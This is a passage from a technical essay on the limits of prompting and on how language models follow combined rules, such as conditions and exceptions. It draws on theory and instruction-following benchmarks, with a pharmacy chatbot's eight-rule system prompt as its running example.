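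$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}$$

Each token $j$ also has a value vector $v_j$, and the head's output at token $i$ is the weighted average $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Now place a single prefix vector at position 0. The scores among the content tokens, meaning the user's message and the reply so far, stay the same, because each score depends only on its own two tokens. The prefix only adds one term to the denominator:

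$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{z_{i0}} + \sum_r e^{z_{ir}}} = (1 - \alpha'_{i0})\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Every content token thus loses the same fraction of its attention. Suppose one word in the father's message gives 0.6 of its attention to "ibuprofen" and 0.2 to "syrup". If the prefix takes half of the attention, these fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and the ratio is still three to one. Averaging the value vectors with the new weights gives the output:

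$$o'_i = \alpha'_{i0}\,v_0 + (1 - \alpha'_{i0})\,o_i$$

A one-vector prefix scales down an attention head's original output and adds a multiple of a fixed vector, $v_0$. The user's message affects only how much of $v_0$ is added. A prefix with several vectors can add different combinations of their value vectors, so it can shift the output in more directions, but the trained prefixes that the researchers examined spread attention over their positions in nearly the same way for every input. Fine-tuning can change the attention scores, so it can make a head attend to different tokens.

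To see whether this matters in practice, they trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while training a prefix of one vector gave 0%. The prefix failed because sorting in descending order requires the head to attend to the largest digits first, and the attention patterns show that it still attended to the smallest.

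A prefix worked much better when the model already had the skill. Another small model was trained on four tasks (sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two), with nothing in the input to indicate which task to perform. One trained prefix vector per task was enough to select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a 12-vector prefix also produced a combination absent from training, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on an unrelated task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer model, a 12-vector prefix scored 0% on this counting task, while LoRA reached 92% with exactly the same number of trainable parameters, so the prefix evidently didn't fail for lack of parameters.

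If, as these results suggest, a prompt mostly brings out skills that a model already has, then a prompt that gets a model to misbehave is evidence that the model already had the skill to do so. Petrov and colleagues conclude from successful attacks of this kind that current alignment methods hide undesirable skills without removing them. A safety rule in a prompt, such as Rule 6, likewise leaves the chatbot's knowledge of children's doses intact.

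### Why deeper layers weaken the limit

The derivation assumes that the content tokens enter the layer unchanged, which is true only of the first layer. Its outputs already contain some of $v_0$, and they become the inputs of the second. Write $\lambda_i$ for $\alpha'_{i0}$, and let $H$ be the matrix that the second layer uses to compute scores. Ignoring the feed-forward network and a constant factor, the second layer's score for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

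$$\begin{aligned} o_i'^{\top} H\, o'_j ={}& \lambda_i \lambda_j\, v_0^{\top} H v_0 + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\, o_i^{\top} H v_0 \\ &+ \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\, v_0^{\top} H o_j + (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\, o_i^{\top} H o_j \end{aligned}$$

The term $v_0^{\top} H o_j$ depends on what token $j$ contains, so a prefix can use it to raise attention to some content tokens over others. For example, a prompt about overdoses could make later layers attend more to "half a bottle". The last term measures how tokens $i$ and $j$ match each other, and at this layer the prefix can only scale it down. Fine-tuning can change the matching itself by changing $H$.

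The effects become much harder to bound once feed-forward networks and dozens more layers are added. Petrov and colleagues still expect prefixes to be less expressive than fine-tuning in deep models, and the failed counting task supports this. But they mostly studied toy models, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained ones.

### Theorems about ordinary text

Both lines of work study trained vectors as well as words. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider only prompts made of ordinary tokens, like the pharmacy's. They define a task as a finite list of queries with one correct answer each, and one prompt must serve them all. They measure success by loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answers higher probability. The prompt can have at most $c\,\ell^d$ tokens, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest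 answer and $c$ and $d$ are constants.

Their first result is that deciding whether any prompt within the length limit achieves a given loss is NP-complete, and finding the best one is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such problems efficiently. The proof takes a standard hard puzzle, choosing true or false for many variables so that a list of short conditions all hold, and constructs a transformer and a task for which finding a good prompt amounts to solving the puzzle. The result holds even for a single query. However, it concerns the worst case, and finding a prompt that is good enough for a trained model may be far easier.

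Their second result is that hard prompts are incomplete. For some lists of queries and some level of loss, no transformer can be prompted to produce every possible list of answers within that loss. The proof uses two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so that no prompt can produce both correct answers. The theorem allows answers of any length. If answer length is capped and the designer knows the queries in advance, a suitable transformer exists, provided that no query is the beginning of another.

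Prompts of different lengths fail in different ways:

- **Very short prompts ($d < 1$).** Here the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's. For any given transformer, once the answers are long enough, a short prompt hardly changes the average loss per token. It may strongly affect the start of the answer, but its influence fades as the answer goes on. There is also a counting problem, because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers.
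- **Very long prompts ($d > 1$).** Here the prompt is so much longer than the query and the answer that it drowns out the query. If two queries have the same length and the same last token, and the prompt makes a certain answer likely for one, it makes that answer almost equally likely for the other. Two customers whose messages were equally long and ended in a question mark would get the same reply.
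- **Prompts in proportion to the answer ($d = 1$).** These can avoid both problems, but the proofs show this only for specially chosen transformers.

Roughly speaking, both failures come from dilution. The attention scores of a fixed network have an upper limit, so a small part of a very long text can have only a small influence on the output. The theorems don't give the length at which this becomes serious for any real model, which could be ten thousand tokens or far more than any model accepts.

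Yu and colleagues also find that, for success on test examples to carry over to new ones, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. For a prompt of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, their bound requires about 2.8 million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the pass rate on the examples is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The number is large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including one chosen to fit the examples. If the developer fixed the prompt before testing, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 185 examples for the same guarantee. It therefore makes sense to reword a prompt using one set of examples and test it on another.

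### Models that a prompt can turn into anything

The opposing results are just as rigorous. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that one fixed transformer can compute any function a computer can, given the right prompt. The proof constructs such a transformer. Its prompt is a program in a tiny language, with instructions to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction or stop. The transformer writes out each step of the program as text before it gives the answer, and it works out the current state from the steps already written. If a function takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, the transformer needs at most on the order of $t \log t$ written steps to compute it.

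The proof assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited room for written steps, and an idealised "hardmax" attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens. The result fails without the written steps, because a transformer that answers immediately can't tell whether the number of 1s in a long input is odd or even.

Other proofs concern approximation and use trained vectors in place of words. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the proof needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence's length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses short prompts and only eight layers, but relies on an unusual activation function in the first layer.

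In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite (though enormous) number of possible functions. They number these functions and build a transformer that contains all of them. The prompt is the number of the function to run. Every function is built into the transformer in advance, which is very different from what happens when a developer writes a new rule.

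These approximation theorems are about continuous functions, but text consists of discrete tokens. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, lists the approximation of discrete functions by prompting as a question for future research.

### The order of the quantifiers

Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved both a limit on prefixes and a universality theorem, and the two are compatible. A universality theorem has the form

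$$\exists\,\theta\;\;\forall f\;\;\exists\,s\;\;\forall x:\;\text{the model with weights } \theta \text{ and prompt } s \text{ computes } f(x)$$

In words, there is some model that a suitable prompt can turn to any task. A developer already has a model, with weights $\theta_0$, and needs the rest of the statement to hold for that one:

$$\forall f\;\;\exists\,s\;\;\forall x:\;\text{the model with weights } \theta_0 \text{ and prompt } s \text{ computes } f(x)$$

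The second statement doesn't follow from the first, just as the existence of programmable computers doesn't make a pocket calculator programmable. The digit sorter is an example of a $\theta_0$ for which the second statement appears to be false. Wang and colleagues similarly prove that some transformer is universal under soft prompts, but that for a given single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, there are simple datasets that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. In his thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025), Petrov reconciles his own two results by explaining that the universal models still have fixed attention over the user's content, but their weights make changing it unnecessary.

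For one kind of task, the model does not need to be specially built. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a soft prompt can almost certainly make a one-layer transformer with random weights compute a reasonably smooth function of a single input vector. Each vector of the soft prompt holds one example of the function, and attention averages the examples, giving more weight to those near the input. This requires freely chosen vectors, which may have to be very large and which a text prompt cannot supply. The problem of relative attention does not arise, because a single input vector has no other content to attend to. Hsu and Lai also point out that the earlier universality results depend on particular weights, which training is not guaranteed to find.

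The order of quantifiers doesn't explain why the incompleteness theorem of Yu and colleagues seems to contradict Turing completeness, because the theorem covers every standard transformer, including specially built ones. The two results rest on different assumptions. The transformer of Qiu and colleagues has hardmax attention, which can pick out one token from a text of any length, so its attention isn't diluted. It may also write any number of intermediate steps, while Yu and colleagues require the answer to come directly after the query.

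The second step of the argument is that models follow prompts by learned generalisation and don't execute them. This is a claim about models as developers now train them, not about the transformer architecture itself, because the transformer constructed to show Turing completeness does execute its prompt.

### From the theorems to eight rules

None of these theorems shows that an ordinary large model can't follow the pharmacy's prompt. The impossibility results show that some task is out of reach, usually one chosen for the proof or drawn from the set of all possible tasks. The pharmacy wants short, polite answers in a common format, and a large model has been trained on a lot of text like that. The prompt and replies are also roughly similar in length, at most a few hundred tokens each, so neither result about extreme lengths clearly applies.

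The two-coin result concerns a mixture of tasks, where the model must work out which task applies, so it is not a theorem about combined rules. Eight rules that all apply at once form a single behaviour, however complicated. On the Bayesian account, an optimal prompt for that behaviour exists if pretraining gave it any weight at all. The 40-layer model that sorted and then added one suggests that a prefix can produce even an unseen combination if its parts are familiar. However, that experiment used a trained prefix in a toy model, and doing two things in a row is a different kind of combination from rule 7, which cancels one rule and leaves another in force.

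The positive theorems are no more useful to the pharmacy. They establish that a prompt exists for some model, but the developer has one particular model and a quickly written prompt. Even if a perfect prompt exists for that model, the eight rules as written may not be it. Theorems about what a prompt can do also don't give a failure rate, so the developer can't use them to determine whether the chatbot will give a dose for a four-year-old once in a hundred conversations or once in a million.

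## Instructions that combine tasks, conditions and exceptions

Only tests can show how often the chatbot will break its rules. If the third step of the argument against prompts is right, a model will do worse on combined instructions than on the same instructions given separately. How much worse depends on how the instructions are combined.

### Four ways to combine instructions

Language is compositional, in that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who understands "reply in Polish" and "reply in JSON" also understands "reply in Polish and in JSON" without having seen the pair. A model has the same ability, called compositional generalisation, if it can handle new combinations of parts that it can already handle separately.

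Instructions combine in four main ways. In the table, $c$ is a constraint on the reply, $p$ is a condition on the customer's message, and $f$ is a task that turns one text into another.

| Combination | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | $c_1 \wedge c_2$ | Speak as the pharmacy's assistant and reply in JSON (rules 1 and 2) |
| Sequence | $y = f_2(f_1(x))$ | Summarise the leaflet, then translate the summary |
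| Condition | $p \rightarrow c$ | If the patient is under 12, give no dose (rule 6) |
| Exception or priority | $(\neg p \rightarrow c_1) \wedge (p \rightarrow c_2)$ | At most 120 words, but in an overdose the emergency number comes first at any length (rules 3 and 7) |

Rules 5 and 8 are also conditions, because they apply only when a customer changes the subject or asks about an order. Rule 4 is a condition with one branch per language. None of the eight rules is a sequence, although "give the emergency number first" sets an order within the reply.

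In logic, an exception is equivalent to a pair of conditions. In a prompt the difference matters, because rule 3 as written covers every reply and the reader doesn't learn of the exception until rule 7. For the same reason, a grader can't judge rule 7 alone. A 150-word reply to the father is fine if the emergency number comes first, but a 150-word reply to a question about opening hours breaks rule 3. "Ignore rule 3" also permits a long reply without requiring one, so a 60-word reply to the father would be fine too. A grader needs the customer's message and both rules, and a program that only counts words will reject some correct replies.

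### ComplexBench

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these types. Its benchmark, ComplexBench, classifies 1,150 instructions as And (conjunction), Chain (sequence) or Selection (condition). Many of the instructions nest one type inside another, but the benchmark has no separate type for exceptions.

Annotators wrote 5,306 yes-or-no questions, one for each constraint and each combination. GPT-4, aided by programs that checked things like length, answered the questions about each reply and agreed with human annotators 87.8% of the time. The table shows the share of questions answered "yes" for three of the 15 models.

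| Type | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 88.1% | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Chain | 76.6% | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| Selection | 76.5% | 70.6% | 54.6% |
| Selection and Chain together | 67.5% | 57.1% | 48.4% |

All 15 models did best on And instructions, even though Selection instructions had fewer constraints on average. But Selection instructions were more than twice as long, and their scoring was stricter because a model that chose the wrong branch failed every question about that branch. So the table probably overstates how much difficulty the conditions themselves add.

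A model can also get a condition right by luck. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues grouped instructions that were identical except for the input that determines which branch applies, and gave credit only if the model got the whole group right. With nested conditions, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups. The pharmacy needs this kind of test because a chatbot that puts the emergency number at the top of every reply would pass a test that used only overdose messages.

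Splitting an instruction into steps and giving them to the model one at a time lowered GPT-3.5's score from 68.2% to 65.2%. The score fell most on the deeply nested instructions. Wen and colleagues suspected that errors accumulated from one step to the next.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The benchmark's survey of real use is probably less dated. In 300 instructions from business users of a chat service, Wen and colleagues found conditions and nested structures that were rare in 300 from ordinary users. This supports the fourth step of the argument, that real system prompts are combinations.

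### Composing two skills from examples

*Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) measured how well models handle each part of a combined task alone, which ComplexBench doesn't do. It used tasks that a model could only learn from examples in the prompt. In one pair of tasks, an asterisk meant "write this word in capitals" and parentheses meant "swap these two words". After ten examples of the separate tasks, the model had to handle an input with both symbols, such as `( * bell * ford )`, where the right answer is "FORD BELL".

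Llama-2-70B and Llama-2-13B both scored 100% on each separate task, but only 37% and 1% on the combined task. When the examples showed the combined task, the scores rose to 100% and 98%. So the models were capable of the combined task, but mostly failed to work it out from examples of the separate tasks.

They did much better when the two tasks applied to different parts of the input. For example, a prompt might teach a model to add one to numbers and to capitalise words, so that "684 cat" should become "685 CAT". Llama-2-70B got 97% of these right. Larger models were generally better at such separable combinations, but size helped much less consistently when one task had to work on the result of another. By loose analogy, the pharmacy's rules on format and language should combine easily because they govern different aspects of the reply, while rules 3 and 7 both govern its length.

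Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, studied what goes wrong in nine combinations from the same test suite. They tested 12 open models, ranging from the first Llama to Llama 3.3 and including two distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1. One combination joins two tasks called opposition and swap. An asterisk means the model must replace each word with its opposite, and a hash sign means it must reverse the order of the two words.

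| Example of | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
| Swap | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |
| Query | `* Rich Humble #` | (the model should write "Proud Poor") |

The real prompts contained up to 30 examples of each single task and up to 10 of the combination, in random order. Adding examples of the combination raised accuracy, but adding examples of the single tasks usually lowered it, even though those examples showed exactly the skills the query required. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each single task rose from 2 to 30.

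The models seemed to fail at the combined task because they imitated only one kind of example, whichever was more common. They often performed only one of the two tasks, for example writing "Poor Proud" and leaving the words in their original order. As Liu and colleagues added opposition examples, more answers matched opposition alone and fewer matched swap or the combination.

The models' choices apparently depended mainly on the symbols. When Liu and colleagues gave the combined examples and the query a different symbol, the number of single-task examples hardly mattered any more, but it still mattered when they kept the symbols and changed the words. They also compared Mistral-7B's attention outputs on 100 combined queries and 100 single-task queries. The outputs were as similar across the two groups as within each group, so they barely reflected the difference between the tasks. For another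 combination, which the model handled well, the two groups were easier to tell apart.

The single-task examples still did harm when the combined examples showed the intermediate step, a technique called chain-of-thought. A combined example then goes from `* Rich Humble #` to `Poor Proud #` to "Proud Poor". In one case, a model correctly turned `* Grow Respect #` into `Shrink Disrespect #`, but then wrote "Respect Grow", applying both operations again when only the swap remained.

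Showing where each example belonged in the sequence worked better. Liu and colleagues gave every example three numbered slots and put question marks in the slots it didn't cover. The opposition example became "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???", and the swap example left Step1 unknown instead. The table gives average accuracy over the nine combinations, with 30 examples of each single task and two of the combination.

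| Model | No steps | Plain steps | Aligned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Accuracy was higher with aligned steps than with no steps in 11 of the 12 models. Plain steps raised accuracy in seven models and brought Llama-3.3-70B to 92.2%, which is better than Liu and colleagues' summary suggests. The difficulty may therefore shrink considerably in models that reason well step by step.

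There is also a theoretical reason for alignment to help. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step is one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible skills. A learner that treats the task as a single unit can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, from about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(T\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. If the learner knows which step each example illustrates, and any two skills give different answers on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, it can identify every step from about

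$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{T}{\delta}\right)$$

examples per step. With 1,000 skills, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, going from five steps to ten raises the first number from 375 to 721 and the second only from 115 to 122. These guarantees are for an ideal learner, and nothing ensures that a language model behaves like one.

If the pharmacy adds examples to its prompt, one example of a complete reply to an overdose message in Polish will probably help more than separate examples of Polish, JSON and emergency numbers.

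### Fine-tuning on combinations

Fine-tuning can cover far more combinations than fit in a prompt, but not all of them. Eight rules already make 28 pairs and 56 triples. So fine-tuning helps with unusual requests only if training on some combinations improves the model's handling of others.

In *Learning to Perform Complex Tasks through Compositional Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Bursztyn, Demeter and colleagues (2022) trained a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 to make recommendations. Given "You don't like cold weather" and a choice between London and Lisbon, it should recommend Lisbon. They split the task by hand into stating facts (Lisbon's average temperature), comparing two places, and making the decision. They trained the model first on the facts, then on comparisons and decisions together.

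Training on all three components (facts, comparisons and decisions) gave 95% accuracy for cities and 74% for restaurants, which the model was less likely to know from pretraining. Training on facts and decisions without comparisons gave 93% and 56% with the same amount of data. Training on facts and comparisons without decisions gave 63% and 54%. The components helped, but the model also needed examples of the whole task.

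Training on decisions about one attribute, such as population, transferred only partly to another, such as temperature. Preferences phrased as negations caused the most errors. Adding 12 statements that explained negations, such as "if you don't like cold weather, you like warmer weather", improved accuracy by 2–6% for cities and 3–16% for restaurants. Several of the pharmacy's rules are negative, so a training set should probably also include examples of negation.

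More recent work mostly studies reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and puzzles, and its results look contradictory. In *OMEGA* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after training, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports 60–70% on unseen combinations of features in programs that simulate bouncing objects, up from almost zero before training. The paper's explanation is that code can be combined by merging modules, whereas the mathematics problems required a new line of reasoning. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between separable and sequential tasks.

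Pretraining also matters. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model pretrained only on single operations scored 0% on tasks that required two operations in a row, even after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did help once the pretraining data included a modest share of combinations.

Once a model can combine a few skills, practice often extends to combining more:

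- *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned two models on texts that each displayed one to three skills. Both got better at combining four or five skills that were absent from the training texts.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by chaining two others. On chains of three, accuracy rose from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.
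- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Training generalised to more numbers and to new solution structures, but some structures stayed difficult even at the same depth.

The training method may matter too. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning avoids copying the most frequent combinations in the training data. Copying would be a risk for the pharmacy, since most of its past conversations presumably pair an ordinary question with a short answer, and very few involve an overdose.

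None of these experiments trained a model to follow rules in a system prompt. Even for reasoning, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning on composition as less understood. It separates three difficulties: longer chains, switching between skills, and dependencies between distant steps. Rule 7 looks most like the last, because it changes a rule some way above it.

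### Written conditions and exceptions

The symbol puzzles are a harsh test because an asterisk has no particular meaning until the examples give it one, whereas "reply in JSON" refers to something that appeared many times in the pretraining data. The models were also mostly small or old, and Liu and colleagues note that they tested nothing as powerful as GPT-5. Three studies from the summer of 2026 are closer to the pharmacy's case because they use written rules and newer models.

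Language models seem to have little trouble with a single condition. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. The models were 93% to 100% accurate in all six languages tested, including Tamil and Sinhala.

Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for the condition inside the model. They ran the model on two prompts and copied the activations at one layer from one run into the other. Suppose the main prompt has the number 8, so the answer is "dog". Copying from a run with the number 3 changed the answer to "cat", as expected. They also copied from a run with the number 8 and the rule reversed, where the condition is true but the answer is "cat". Copying from a middle layer of that run left the answer at "dog",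 so this layer carried whether the condition was true, not which word to write. Later layers carried the word itself. They found no reusable component for choosing the answer, because what they learned from "dog" and "cat" did not transfer to another pair of words.

Nested exceptions are harder. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, invented a law on who may crew a spacecraft. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence ($A$). People aged 60 or over are exempt ($B$), unless the mission is orbital ($C$), but anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt ($D$). An applicant thus meets this requirement if

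$$A \lor (B \land \neg C) \lor D$$

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence qualifies through $D$. GPT-5.4 got this right in all three of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 in one of three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of three.

Every frontier model tested scored 100% on simpler rules with one or two levels, taken from British immigration requirements. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 also scored 100% on the spacecraft law, but Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right (89.7%). Ten more attempts at each of the seven missed cases produced no correct answers, so taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped. A prompt that stressed the exemptions reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful acceptances, and accuracy fell to 64.7%.

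By April most of the errors had disappeared and Opus 4.6 failed on 1.5% of the cases, although the model's name was the same. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which deploys a rule engine that it presents as the alternative, and they designed the cases to expose this weakness. The requested answer format also put the verdict before the reasoning, which may have hurt models that don't reason beforehand. Still, the unannounced change matters to any developer who relies on an earlier test.

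Models performed worst in *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each question described a situation that called for five rules from a pool of 200. The best average score was about 54 out of 100. Models applied rules with exceptions correctly 34.6% of the time, the lowest rate among six types of rule, though the highest was only 42.7%. They averaged 28.4 points on questions about which rule takes priority and 43.5 on questions about special cases. The length of the chain of rules made a bigger difference, with average scores falling from 68.1 for two steps to 40.0 for three and 31.2 for four.

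These numbers are weak evidence of how models handle a prompt with eight rules, because the models first had to find five relevant rules among 200. When MiniMax-M2.7 saw only the relevant ones, its score rose from 25.4 to 40.5. The researchers also switched reasoning off wherever they could and set it to low for Gemini, which limited the feature that would probably have helped most. But models also do poorly on real prompts. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark drawn from 50 real agent applications, also identified conditions as a source of difficulty, and the best model it tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely.

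The third step of the argument therefore holds much better for some kinds of combination than for others. Rule 7 has one condition and cancels one rule, so it is much shallower than the spacecraft law and closer to the rules on which frontier models made no errors. But those models only had to return a verdict, while the chatbot has to write a reply that also satisfies the other rules.

The developer could also move the exception into rule 3: "Use at most 120 words, unless the message mentions an overdose." The model would then not have to connect two distant rules to apply the right limit. None of these studies compared the two wordings, but the pharmacy could test both on pairs of messages that differ only in whether they mention an overdose.

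## Why simple rules fail when there are many of them

Moving the exception into rule 3 may fix the problem with the word limit, but the reply to the father must also satisfy the other rules. A model that rarely breaks any particular rule can still produce many replies that break at least one.

### The arithmetic of joint compliance

Suppose the chatbot follows each of its eight rules in 98% of replies, and breaking one rule doesn't change the chance of breaking another. It then follows all eight in $0.98^8$, or 85%, of replies. To follow all eight in 99% of replies, it would have to follow each rule 99.87% of the time, or break it only about once in 800 replies. The table gives the share of replies that follow every rule, assuming independent failures.

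| Rate for each rule | 8 rules | 12 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 2% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 20% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 92% |

To define the two rates exactly, take $m$ replies with $k$ constraints each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if reply $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{all-constraints rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

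The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a reply that misses one constraint counts the same as a reply that misses all of them.

If every constraint has the same success rate $p$ and failures are independent, the all-constraints rate is $p^k$. Even if failures are not independent, it must lie between $1 - k(1-p)$ and $p$. It reaches the lower limit when no reply breaks more than one rule, because the failures are then spread over as many replies as possible. It reaches the upper limit when the same replies break every rule. For eight rules at 98%, the limits are 84% and 98%, so the independent figure of 85% is close to the worst case. A developer with a fairly reliable chatbot can therefore add up the rules' failure rates to get a safe estimate of how often a reply will break at least one. The pattern of failures matters much more when the chatbot is unreliable. At 41% per rule, the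 all-constraints rate could be anything from 0% to 41%.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

This arithmetic treats the rate for each rule as fixed, but a model may follow a rule less reliably when other rules accompany it. Vasileva (2026) measured this in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt contains a topic and 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. For one prompt, the model had to write a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check every constraint, and another program filters out combinations that no text could satisfy. Vasileva ran 15 models on about 4,500 prompts.

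The average per-constraint rate with $k$ constraints closely fits

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint costs about 8% of whatever rate was left. At eight constraints, the models met about 41% of the constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of replies. The last column of the next table gives the smallest number of constraints at which the all-constraints rate fell below 50%.

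| Model | Rate with one constraint | Per-constraint rate with eight | All-constraints rate below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

For 12 of the 15 models, this threshold was three or lower.

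Even if a model meets each constraint almost every time, its chance of meeting all of them soon approaches zero as constraints are added, because the success rates multiply. Vasileva considers this the main cause of the collapse, but it explains only a small part of the best model's decline. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints given alone. At that rate, it would have met seven at once 89% of the time, but it did so less than half the time. Most of the loss came from the model meeting each constraint less often when given more of them. A developer who tests each rule separately and multiplies the results will therefore probably overestimate how often the model follows all of them.

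The fall may occur because the model loses track of some constraints, or because a text that satisfies all of them is harder to write. The second explanation is quite plausible here, because the filter rejected about 98% of the random combinations of 12 constraints as impossible. Many of the remaining combinations presumably allow few valid texts.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, makes a similar criticism of earlier benchmarks and tries to avoid the problem by using rules that can't interfere with each other. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so there is exactly one correct result at each place. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the rules applied to every word in the text, it could handle 18 or 19. So GPT-5.5's threshold of seven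 applies to constraints that compete within the same short text, and isn't a general limit on how many instructions a model can follow at once.

### Which constraints fail first

Models almost always met each constraint below when it was the only one in the prompt, but the rates averaged over all the prompts in Vasileva's test were very different.

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all prompts |
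|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write a list with an exact number of bullets | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the first letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences | 100% | 40% |

Compliance with constraints on the structure or order of the text generally fell from its initial rate about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on particular words and letters. Vasileva's explanation is that a model can follow some constraints with a single decision, such as avoiding a word, but has to track others, such as a sentence count, until the end of the reply.

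The evidence for this comes from near misses. A reply of 48 words where the prompt asked for 50 gets a partial score of 0.96 but still fails. Constraints with a large gap between partial score and pass rate tended to decline faster, with a correlation of 0.58 in magnitude. The explanation doesn't fit every case, since bullet lists had a gap of only 3 points but still fell from 99% to 67%, while avoiding a letter had a gap of 49 points and hardly declined. Another likely reason is that a count depends on the whole text, so any word the model adds or removes to follow one rule can change the count for another.

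The ranking also depends on which constraints a benchmark includes. In an earlier version with 30 constraint types and 14 models, Vasileva found that performance declined fastest on constraints about relations between items, such as putting animals in order from pairwise comparisons. In both versions, she concluded that models become unreliable beyond five or six constraints.

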